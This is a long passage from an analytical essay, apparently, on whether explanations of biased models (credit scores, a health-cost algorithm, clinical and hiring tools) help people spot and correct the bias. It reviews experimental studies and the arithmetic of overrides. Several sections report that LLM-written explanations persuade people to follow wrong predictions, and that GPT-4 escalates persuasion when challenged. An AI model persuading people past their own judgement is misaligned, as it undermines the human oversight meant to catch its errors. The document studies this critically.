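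A counterfactual explanation can be falsely reassuring in the same way. "Changing this applicant's sex would not change the result" is true of every model that does not use sex. It is more useful to ask what her whole file would have looked like if she had been a man. She would not have gone to a women's college, so her score would have been one point higher, at +0.3, and she would have been approved. By this standard, which Kusner and Loftus call counterfactual fairness, the college model is unfair to her.

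Applying the standard requires a causal model, a diagram of which facts about a person influence which others. The model is used to judge whether a man with her background would have had the same job or asked for the same amount. Several causal models can fit the same data equally well, so the answer depends partly on assumptions that experiments and expert knowledge have to support, and an officer cannot work it out from a chart.

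Leaving out a protected attribute can still help, as it did with the "fair" model in the European Commission's experiment, but how much depends on how well the remaining inputs predict that attribute. Also, a bank that never records applicants' sex cannot calculate its own parity ratio without estimating which applicants are women.

Another weakness of counterfactual explanations is that several can be true at once. Under the college model, the refused woman would have been approved if she had gone to a different college, or if she had asked for less than $5,000. A bank that gives her only the second explanation tells her something accurate and useful but doesn't reveal the bias.

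Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, tested what people notice when explanations mention only legitimate factors. Their 294 participants acted as hiring managers and chose between two candidates 60 times, first 20 times alone, then 20 times with an AI's recommendations, then 20 times alone again. Each candidate had scores for experience, education, references and soft skills, and a photograph that was the only sign of gender. When the candidates were a man and a woman, the simulated AI always recommended the man to some participants and always recommended the woman to others, regardless of the scores. About half of the participants also saw an explanation, for example that the AI would have recommended candidate B if B's education score had been higher.

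These explanations were false as well as incomplete, because a higher education score would not have changed a recommendation that depended on gender. The experiment is therefore not a clean test of accurate explanations, but it still helps show how easily people can see a bias when the evidence for it is in the photographs and the explanation is about qualifications.

Participants followed about 70% of the recommendations when the candidates had comparable qualifications, and explanations did not significantly change that rate. Only 8 of the 294 participants reported noticing any systematic bias. That figure probably understates how many noticed, because the question was optional and about a third of participants gave no substantive answer. But 51 people tried to work out the AI's rule, suggesting, for example, a preference for education or for the candidate on the left.

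The recommendations also affected the last 20 choices, which participants made alone. Those who had seen no explanations shifted towards the gender the AI had favoured, while those who had seen explanations shifted towards the other. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked resistance, perhaps because people were partly aware of the bias. The result is surprising and rests on limited data. The researchers analysed only pairs with equal total scores, to exclude real differences in qualifications, and just 130 participants, 31 to 37 in each group, had seen such pairs both before and after the recommendations. If the reversal is real, it is not much of a safeguard, because it replaces a bias against one gender with a bias against the other.

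### When the model predicts the wrong thing

The borrowing model has a well-known counterpart in American healthcare. Hospitals and insurers use a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, obtained the algorithm's scores, inputs and target for patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and hospitals treated that prediction as a measure of need.

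The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the median risk score, costs in the following year averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

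The scores could predict costs accurately but illness inaccurately because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, a Black patient's care cost $1,801 less per year. The researchers point to barriers such as transport and inflexible jobs, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. They estimated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

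An accurate explanation of one of these scores would have shown the patient's diagnoses, medicines and past costs, each raising or lowering the prediction by a sensible amount. A patient with low past costs, for example, will probably have low future costs. The attributions add up to the difference between the patient's score and the average score, and that sum does not include the patient's actual need. To find the bias, someone has to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict and then compare the scores with a separate measure of health.

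Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, study this problem in general. They use the term label bias for a systematic difference between the outcome in the training data and the outcome people care about. Courts, for example, want to know who will commit a crime, but their data record who was arrested. If neighbourhoods have little effect on how much crime people commit, and two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences there to build up the same record. But that person is more likely to be arrested again.

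A model trained on arrests will therefore raise this person's risk score because of the neighbourhood. An attribution that shows the increase is accurate, and many readers would find it plausible, but the increase is in the wrong direction for predicting future crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues consider models that are linear in a given input. They prove that leaving the input out improves predictions of the true outcome if, with the other inputs held fixed, its correlations with the recorded outcome and the true outcome have opposite signs. The correlation with the true outcome is usually unknown, since nobody has a complete record of who committed crimes. The attribution alone does not show which input to remove to improve the model.

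Other kinds of test can detect a bad target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes one called AEquity, which tests the data and doesn't require anyone to interpret the explanation of an individual score. The researchers compared three possible targets (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) using 1,024 records from the same health data, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. AEquity could identify the target that produced the least bias.

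Once people know that the prediction target causes the bias, they can remove much of it by changing the target. Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the model instead predicted an index that combined health and cost, still without race as an input, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

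The hospital's doctors had done much less to correct the problem. They received information from patients' records and claims and could decide whom to enrol. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made this 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have made it 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the doctors were not responsible for the whole shortfall.

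### Showing the gap between groups

If explanations of single cases hide a group pattern, designers could explain the pattern directly. For a linear score, they can average each input's attribution over all women and over all men, then subtract one average from the other. In the college model, the average attribution for college is −0.1 for women and +0.1 for men, so this input accounts for 0.2 points of the difference between their average scores. The full-time work and loan size inputs add to the difference only if men and women differ in them on average.

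For models that do not simply add up their inputs, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, the parole study by Daish and colleagues, proposes a method based on shuffling. One measures the gap between groups, randomly swaps the values of one input among all the people in the data, and measures the gap again. Repeating the swap K times gives

contribution of an input = original gap − average gap after K shuffles

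Suppose a loan model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, a gap of 20 points. If shuffling the colleges among applicants reduces the gap to 5 points on average, college contributes 15 points. An officer who saw that figure could see college's effect on the gap without knowing that Bryn Mawr is a women's college.

Daish and colleagues built a graphic to display such numbers. A dashed line shows the size and direction of the model's overall ethnic bias, and bars show how much each input contributes. They tested it on 48 Americans with no special expertise, half Black and half White, who decided whether to grant parole. The cases came from real criminal records, which the researchers had altered so that race and sex no longer predicted reoffending. Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI's recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and the graphic, in varying order.

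On most of the paper's measures, people were significantly fairer with the graphic than when they decided alone. The gap between their parole denial rates for Black and White candidates fell from 27.1 percentage points to 14.4, and the gap between men and women fell from 22.9 to 11.7. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The paper also reports that participants' denials became more accurate, with the share that went to people who had reoffended rising from 45% to 63%. That increase is hard to interpret, because half of the candidates had reoffended, and at 60% accuracy more than half of all denials must have gone to reoffenders. The 45% may reflect participants who denied very few cases.

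A more serious problem is that the number of decisions rose from 8 to 32. The researchers calculated a gap for each participant and ignored its direction, so chance differences count as bias and do not cancel out. These differences are large when there are few decisions. A person who denies parole to three of four Black candidates and two of four White ones has a gap of 25 points because of a single case. If somebody with no bias at all decided by tossing a coin, the average gap with n candidates from each group would be

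expected gap = (2n)! / (n! × n! × 4ⁿ)

| | Alone | With recommendations | With recommendations and graphic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Reported racial gap in denials (points) | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Gap expected from coin tosses (points) | 27.3 | 19.6 | 14.0 |

The coin tosses reproduce almost all of the improvement. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect of the unequal numbers of cases, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures. Their experiment does not establish whether the graphic made anyone fairer. A repeat with equal numbers could settle this.

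Even a positive result would have been weak evidence about real systems, because the recommendations were right only half the time by design and the bias figures in the graphic came from a random number generator. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They rated the system 65 out of 100 for ease of use with the graphic and 76 without any AI.

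Goyal and colleagues offer better evidence that information about groups can help. Their disclosure was much simpler than a graphic. It amounted to telling people that the model approved women about two-thirds as often as men. Even this raised parity by 0.10 among people who saw colleges and explanations. Identifying which women the model had wrongly refused is a separate problem, which the disclosure did not address.

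An organisation that can calculate such a gap might do better to repair the model than to warn its staff. Goyal and colleagues agree that repair is preferable, but point out that it is not always possible. For instance, a bank that buys its scores from another company may be unable to change the model but still able to measure the gap in its own approvals. To do that, the bank needs to know or estimate each applicant's sex and have enough cases to distinguish a real gap from chance.

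To show the bias, an explanation has to compare the model's predictions with the right outcome for each group. In the Obermeyer study, a graphic comparing predicted with actual costs for Black and White patients would have shown the hospital's doctors almost no bias.

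## Whether people who see bias correct the right decisions

If the explanation shows the loan officer that the model marks women down, the officer may judge the model unfair, override it more often, or override it in the cases where it is wrong. Only the third response reliably helps the 15 creditworthy women whom the model refused, and an officer can do the first two without doing the third.

Much of the early research measured only how fair people judged a model to be. Dodge and colleagues showed more than 160 online workers four styles of explanation for a model that predicted reoffending, and asked them to rate its fairness. Some styles made the model seem less fair than others did, and people's existing views about algorithmic fairness affected how they reacted. A bank could use ratings like these to learn how its officers feel about a model, but not to predict how they will handle the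 next file.

### What overriding does to the numbers

The bank's model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and its recommendations are correct for 80 people in each group. An officer who distrusts the model but cannot tell where it goes wrong might reverse a tenth of its recommendations at random. Among the men, 6 approvals become refusals and 4 refusals become approvals, which leaves 58 approved. The same calculation for the women gives 42. The parity ratio rises only from 0.67 to 0.72. Of the 20 reversals, about 4 correct a mistake and 16 create one.

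| What the officer does | Men approved | Women approved | Parity ratio | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 160 |
| Reverses a random tenth of all recommendations | 58 | 42 | 0.72 | 148 |
| Reverses 8 refusals of women, chosen at random | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 156 |
| Reverses 8 wrong refusals of women | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 168 |

As before, the parity ratio cannot distinguish well-chosen reversals from random ones.

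Random reversals always narrow a gap between groups. If the officer reverses a share f of all recommendations, and f is less than a half, then on average

new gap = (1 − 2f) × old gap

If the officer reverses 10% of the recommendations at random, the gap in approval rates falls from 20 points to 16, and the error-rate disparity also shrinks by a fifth. To reach a parity ratio of 0.80 with random reversals, the officer would have to reverse about 22% of the recommendations and would be right about 67% of the time instead of 80%. At 50%, the decisions are completely random and both disparities disappear. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that the people using a model have found its bias, since careless reversals would also shrink the gap.

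Overriding makes decisions more accurate only if the corrective overrides outnumber the detrimental ones. If p is the share of recommendations that are correct, this requires

(override rate for wrong recommendations) ÷ (override rate for correct ones) > p ÷ (1 − p)

If a model is right 80% of the time, the officer must be more than four times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one for the overrides to fix more errors than they introduce. If the model is right 95% of the time, the officer must be more than 19 times as likely. A more accurate model leaves fewer errors to correct, but the officer must be better at distinguishing them from correct recommendations.

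### Professors and teachers

Schoeffer and colleagues measured fairness judgements, the number of overrides and their accuracy in a single experiment. They asked 600 lay people to each judge whether the subjects of 14 biographies were professors or teachers, with a small bonus for each correct answer. Everyone saw the same model recommendations, which were right for 8 of the 14. The six mistakes all followed a stereotype, with the model labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

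The researchers trained two models on separate vocabularies so that they could change the explanation while keeping the advice constant. One model used only words relevant to the occupation, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other used only words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", and less obvious words such as "dance" and "engineering". They then chose biographies on which the two models agreed. One group of participants saw task-relevant words highlighted, another saw gendered words highlighted, and a third saw no highlighting.

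| | No explanation | Task-relevant words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of people's decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Rated fairness of the model (1 to 5) | not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap between women and men in how often people took professors for teachers | 19.3 points | larger | 9.7 points |

Participants rated the model with gendered words a full point less fair than the one with task-relevant words, and they overrode it more often. Across both explained models, participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of the recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. But the additional overrides were no more likely to be corrective. Among those who saw gendered words, the ratio of corrective to detrimental overrides was about the same however fair they thought the model was, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the three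 groups.

Participants had some ability to spot mistakes. In every group they made more corrective overrides than detrimental ones, presumably because they read the biographies. The highlighting did not improve that ability.

The disparities changed because the errors moved from one group to another. Without explanations, people mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers, but 22% of the men. When the explanations showed gendered words, people made this mistake less often about women and more often about men, and the gap halved. Task-relevant words had the opposite effect. People became less willing to question the label "professor" when the model gave it to a man, and the disparities grew. This may be the more troubling result for a bank, because a lawful credit model's explanations will mostly look relevant to the task.

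The choice of biographies helps to explain why accuracy did not improve. The model labelled six women as teachers, but only three of them were. A participant who saw the gendered words and reversed all six labels would have corrected three mistakes and made three new ones. Doing better required evidence about the person's occupation, which a highlighted "she" does not provide. The odds are worse for the loan officer. Only 15 of the 60 refused women would repay, so an officer who reverses refusals because the chart has a bar for sex will make three new mistakes for every one the officer corrects.

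A refusal based on sex is arguably unjust even if the woman would not have repaid. That is a reason to make a new decision that disregards her sex, but the new decision might also be a refusal. Schoeffer and colleagues also cite real examples in which including a protected attribute leaves women or Black people better off. An officer who overrides the model whenever sex appears on the chart could undo that benefit.

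The experiment also correlated ratings with overrides but did not manipulate them separately, so a low opinion of the model may not have caused the overrides. Participants rated the model after finishing the task, and some may have rated it poorly because they had often disagreed with it. Each person also saw only one kind of highlighting, whereas a real system might highlight a gendered word in one file and a job title in the next.

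### Bids for rental rooms

Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, found that explanations made decisions less fair even though the bias was visible. Participants acted as travel agents and bid for one-night stays in New York for clients. Each listing had 21 features, including the host's race. Participants earned half the difference between the client's budget and their bid, but nothing if they bid below the host's minimum price. With a budget of $200 and a minimum price of $135, for example, a bid of $140 earned $30 in the game's currency and a bid of $130 earned nothing. Participants therefore had to guess each host's minimum price as closely as possible.

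For the first ten listings, four groups received price predictions from a model. The model was either strongly or only slightly biased against Black hosts, and its predictions came with or without an explanation that coloured each feature by how much it raised or lowered the price prediction. A fifth group bid without a model. The researchers checked that the strongly biased model's explanations consistently showed a relatively large reduction for a Black host. With the slightly biased model, race made very little difference.

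Wang and colleagues measured unfairness as the average bid to Black hosts minus the average bid to White hosts, with each bid expressed as a share of the client's budget. The median was −0.004 for people who used the less biased model and −0.082 for those who used the strongly biased one, or about $16 less for Black hosts on a $200 budget. Explanations widened the gap, from a median of −0.011 to −0.023. Participants also bid on two closely matched listings whose hosts differed in race, and the median gap for those was zero without explanations and −0.036 with them.

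The researchers suggest that the explanations made the bias look like a real pattern the model had discovered, so people felt justified in following it. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The explanations' effects were also fairly small, and the comparison combined people who used the strongly biased model with people whose explanations gave race almost no weight. The researchers excluded about a third of the 678 participants for inattention or implausibly low bids, leaving 459 in the analysis.

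The participants may also have been using the explanation sensibly, given what they were paid to do. The listings came from real Airbnb data, in which Black hosts charged less. Even after the researchers matched listings on features such as size and neighbourhood, the average price was about $135 for Black hosts and $162 for White hosts. A lower bid to a Black host could therefore be both a more accurate guess and an act of discrimination. Whether overriding the model counts as a correction depends on whether the aim is to predict prices or to treat hosts equally.

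People's bids were less biased than the model's predictions, which Wang and colleagues read as a sign that people can correct some of a model's bias. The arithmetic of overriding suggests a more modest interpretation. Someone who has no bias of their own and always bids halfway between their own estimate and the model's will halve the model's bias without noticing it. To see whether people weighed the advice differently for different hosts, the researchers calculated

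influence = (bid − average unaided bid) ÷ (model's prediction − average unaided bid)

A value of 0 means the participant ignored the model, and 1 means the participant adopted its prediction. When the model's prediction was lower than the average unaided bid, users of the less biased model gave it about the same weight for hosts of both races. Users of the strongly biased model gave it more weight when the host was Black, by a median of 0.09. Explanations seemed to have an effect in the same direction, though that result fell just short of significance. People who were correcting the bias would have given low predictions less weight when the host was Black.

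The researchers then took the model away, and everyone bid on ten more listings alone. The five groups no longer differed significantly in how they treated Black and White hosts. The study therefore detected no lasting bias from using the biased model and no lasting improvement in fairness from seeing its explanations. Wang and colleagues point out that participants received no feedback on their bids until the end and that ten listings may be too few to learn from. Their null result is therefore weak evidence about an officer who uses a biased model every day. Kuhl and Bush, however, found that people's choices between job candidates shifted after a biased model's recommendations stopped, although that evidence was thin.

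### Clinicians and a model that relied on age

Lay people might lack the knowledge to tell good advice from bad. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues therefore tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause. They assessed two patients without a model and then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

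In this experiment, a "biased" model was one that the researchers had deliberately trained to rely on something irrelevant to the diagnosis. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The bias concerned an age group, but the harm was a wrong diagnosis rather than the refusal of a benefit, and the experiment mainly measured accuracy, not the gap between old and young patients.

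On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The models changed that as follows:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points. Adding heatmaps raised it by about 2 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so heatmaps may still have some benefit. But even with a gain of 7.2 points, clinicians who saw the biased model's predictions and heatmaps would have been about 4 points less accurate than clinicians with no model.

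Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had meant the explanations to be obvious and expected participants to notice that something was wrong with the model. The biased predictions mainly led clinicians to diagnose illnesses that patients did not have, so most of the lost accuracy was in specificity, the share of patients without a condition whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it.

Nearly 67% of the participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive, so only about a third were well placed to read a brightly coloured collarbone as a warning. The others may have thought it was a software quirk, or that the model had found something they had missed. To recognize the bias, a clinician has to work out that bone density indicates age and that the model is using age as a shortcut, much as the loan officer has to know that Bryn Mawr is a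 women's college. The accuracy figures alone do not show whether clinicians missed the bias or saw it and followed the prediction anyway. If most missed it, training might help more than this result suggests.

### Reviews of explanations and accuracy

Most research on explanations does not involve protected groups and measures only whether people make more accurate decisions. It is still relevant because correcting a biased model also requires people to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 74 studies by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, was the standard reference for several years. On average, people working with a model did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations did not change this.

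That comparison does not isolate what an explanation adds to a recommendation. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) isolates this by comparing people who received a model's output and an explanation with people who received only the output. Across experiments with 7,706 participants, those given explanations performed 0.09 standard deviations better. In the experiment with professors and teachers, where participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, an effect of that size would be 1.2 points, or about one more correct biography for every six people.

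Even this small gain may be too high an estimate. Haag graded each study for flaws in its methods, such as unclear randomisation or selective reporting:

| Risk that flaws distorted the study | Effect of adding an explanation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| High | 0.28 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| Low | 0.05 (not significant) |

The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had an estimated effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. But people with a model and an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the model's output. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment with the same pattern, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions,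 and to 88.5% when they also saw explanations, a further gain that was not significant.

A larger and more recent analysis looks more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and summarise 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The improvement over people working alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. But comparing with unaided people does not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways too. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory, and they excluded simple predictive models, which include many of the scores used in lending.

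An average near zero can hide real successes. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two earlier experiments. In one, people had to detect deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation improved their accuracy. In the other, they judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations helped little because they contained almost no information that people had not already used. This suggests that explanations help only when they give the reader new information about the right answer. A bar for sex shows the loan officer how the model reached its output, but very little about whether this applicant will repay. People may still rely on an explanation that lacks such information. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones.

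### Feedback, expertise and real files

The typical experiment gives people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the usual design was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 studies gave such feedback in any condition.

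Berger and colleagues compared the performance of people and models together with the better of the two alone. When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they had both, it did better by 0.30. The second estimate comes from only 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative. None of the studies varied feedback within one experiment, and those that provided it may have differed in other ways. It is still reasonable to think feedback helps, because an officer who learns which refusals were mistakes can find out what a misleading chart looks like.

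Lenders get this feedback late and only in part. If the officer approves a loan, the bank eventually learns whether the customer repaid. If the officer refuses, it usually learns nothing, so the bank's records would not show that the 15 women the model wrongly refused were creditworthy. Officers would see their detrimental overrides of refusals as defaults, but they would not see the wrong refusals they left in place. They could learn from this to override less, even where the model is biased. A bank could gather the missing evidence by approving a small random sample of refused applicants, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

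Laboratory participants differ from working professionals in ways that could shift the results in either direction. A lay participant has no career at stake and no experience of the task, and may spend less than a minute on each case. A loan officer knows the business and might recognise an applicant whom the model has misjudged, but also has targets to meet and a manager who may ask why the officer departed from the score. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had the relevant training and still followed the biased model, though they were answering a web survey, had a median age of 34 and could not examine a patient or ask a colleague to look at the X-ray.

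Written cases also fix the evidence in advance. Schoeffer's participants had one short biography and no way to look the person up. A loan officer who suspects a wrong refusal can ask for payslips or call the applicant, and may learn something about her ability to repay that was not in the model or its explanation. An experiment that only lets people accept or reverse a recommendation cannot measure how much such checks help.

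The models in the experiments also made mistakes much more often than a usable system would. Schoeffer's model was wrong about 6 of 14 biographies, and half of the model predictions shown to Jabbour's clinicians came from a biased model. Indiscriminate overriding does less harm when the error rate is high. With Schoeffer's model, overriding improves accuracy once a person is 1.3 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one, compared with 4 times for the bank's model. People who could not get better at picking out the wrong recommendations in the experiments would need much better evidence to do so with the bank's model.

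## Explanations that persuade, and explanations people do not read

Most of the experiments so far explained a model's output with charts, coloured words or heatmaps. A language model can instead write the loan officer a paragraph that argues for refusing the applicant. The officer may find it so convincing that they stop looking for mistakes, or may choose not to read it because it might show something they would rather not know. In both cases the 15 creditworthy women are still refused, even if the officer could easily have seen the information that could have helped them.

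### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Cohen, Feng and Bloch, working with Sarit Kraus, argued in 2026 that explanations written by language models create a "persuasion paradox": they make people more confident and more inclined to follow the model, without reliably making them more accurate. In one of the team's experiments, 100 people solved visual puzzles by choosing the shape that completes a pattern. Twenty worked alone, and the other 80 had one of four kinds of help from a model. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports these results for two of the four:

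| | Written explanation | Model's estimate of the probability that it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the model when it was right | 84.2% | 75.8% |
| Recovered when it was wrong | 16.2% | 37.5% |

The gap in recovery is large, but each group had only 20 people. In the first version of the paper, the team wrote that explanations "substantially suppress" recovery from errors. In August they posted a revision with a new title, in which they reported that recovery did not differ significantly across the four kinds of help (p = 0.055). If all four kinds were equally good, differences at least this large would occur in about one in 18 experiments. The team concluded in the revision that "no single support strategy is universally effective."

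Even at face value, the figures do not show that explanations make people less accurate overall. If a model is right with probability p, then

accuracy = p × (share followed when right) + (1 − p) × (share recovered when wrong)

With the rates in the table, written explanations give higher accuracy than probabilities once the model is right more than about 72% of the time. These rates come from visual puzzles and may not hold for loans, but suppose they did at the bank, whose model is right 80% of the time. The officer would be right in about 71% of cases with explanations and 68% with probabilities. However, the officer would overturn only about 2 of the 15 wrongful refusals of women with explanations, compared with about 6 with probabilities. A bank that tracked only accuracy would therefore choose explanations, even though they leave more of the bias in place.

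A larger medical experiment found the same kind of split. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnoses. Explanations raised their accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it when the AI was wrong. That loss would have to exceed 17 points to cancel the gain. Explanations can therefore raise average accuracy while lowering it for the people the model misjudges, who come disproportionately from one group if the model is biased.

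The puzzle result reversed when Cohen's team used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty people each answered ten questions with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who read its written explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers and 47.0% for those who also saw probabilities. The explanation group recovered from 47.5% of the model's errors, compared with 35.0% for the probability group. A likely reason for the reversal is that readers can check an explanation of a logic question by rereading the passage, while comparing a description of a visual pattern with the picture is laborious. The model and the style of explanation also changed between the two experiments, so the task may not fully explain the difference.

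In a third experiment, 27 people answered each visual puzzle three times. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the model's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose when they saw the explanation. A loan officer who became more confident without becoming more accurate might feel less need to ask for payslips.

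### Written reasons for rejecting a proposal

Screening competition entries is closer to a loan officer's work. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, which holds contests for projects with a social purpose. They asked 72 experts and 156 other screeners to judge 48 entries in a global health contest. Some screeners worked alone, some received pass-or-fail recommendations from the language model GPT-4, and some received the recommendations with written reasons.

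Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. Written reasons made no significant difference to how often screeners followed the AI on objective criteria, which could be quantified. On subjective criteria, which depend on personal judgement, screeners given written reasons followed the AI's recommendations 12 percentage points more often than those given recommendations alone, and experts were as susceptible as other screeners.

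The researchers also tracked screeners' mouse movements. When a recommendation was to fail an entry on an objective criterion, screeners who engaged with it more closely overrode it more often, particularly if it came with written reasons. On subjective criteria, screeners who engaged more closely agreed more often. This fits the contrast between logic questions and visual puzzles, since a screener can check a claim about an objective criterion against the entry itself.

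Following the AI more often did not improve the decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper on the experiment, reports that both kinds of AI help led to better screening than none, but that adding written reasons to the recommendations brought no further improvement. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the newest version finds that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. When the AI wrongly recommended rejection, screeners who read its reasons followed it too often. The researchers say that people relied on the text instead of checking for themselves, and so made fewer "productive overrides" (called corrective overrides in this reference).

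"Wrong" here means that a panel of four experts disagreed, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. Nobody yet knows which projects will succeed. The experiment did not compare protected groups, but it is relevant to bias because the reasons screeners accepted too readily were reasons for rejection, and the bank's model harms women mainly by refusing them.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* casts doubt on whether a bank can avoid the problem by asking the language model for a plainer style. Its 320 participants predicted people's incomes or students' results, with explanations written to be neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Compared with a prediction alone, only the neutral explanations significantly increased how often people followed the AI. The extremely persuasive ones may have put people off. None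 of the styles changed participants' accuracy, even though they learned after every case whether they had been right.

Expertise may give some protection, despite the result at MIT Solve. DHInsights describes a study in which trained clinicians resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with written explanations and 25.8% with the prediction alone, but the difference was not significant. The explanations did bring the clinicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, the reverse of what happened with the puzzles.

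Questioning the model further may not help. The study *GenAI as a Power Persuader* examined professionals who challenged GPT-4's output. Hila Lifshitz, a co-author, told MIT Sloan that such systems end up "escalating persuasion when challenged".

### Explanations people choose not to see

All of these participants were shown the explanation. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied what happens when people can decline it. In the main experiment of *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender. Rand (2026) reports in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* that the experiment had 2,512 participants.

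Each participant considered two unemployed people who had asked to borrow $10,000. A model estimated one borrower's risk of default at below 10% and the other's at above 90%. The participant could follow the model and fund only the low-risk borrower, or override it and fund both. The loans were real, and participants knew that their answers would decide the funding if a random draw selected them. Some received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1 if the loan was repaid, so they, like the lender, gained from repayment.

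Before deciding, participants could choose to see an explanation of how the model had reached its rating. The explanation could reveal that race and gender had counted against the high-risk borrower. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation.

Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the scores than those with a fixed bonus, but less willing to see the explanation. Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, puts the difference in avoidance at 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5% in relative terms. This implies that about 45% of the fixed-bonus group and about 54% of the repayment-bonus group declined the explanation. The institute's overall figure suggests somewhat more avoidance, so the difference between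 the groups is more certain than the rates themselves.

Chan also tested whether people skipped the explanation simply because reading takes effort. In one version, set out in the registered plan *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), the two borrowers differed not in race and gender but in whether their phone numbers were odd or even, and the gap between the two bonus groups almost disappeared. The gap also shrank when Chan described the explanation as purely financial. People with money at stake therefore seem to have been avoiding evidence of discrimination in particular, because it would have made the profitable choice harder to justify to themselves. A firm may have a similar motive for not testing its model.

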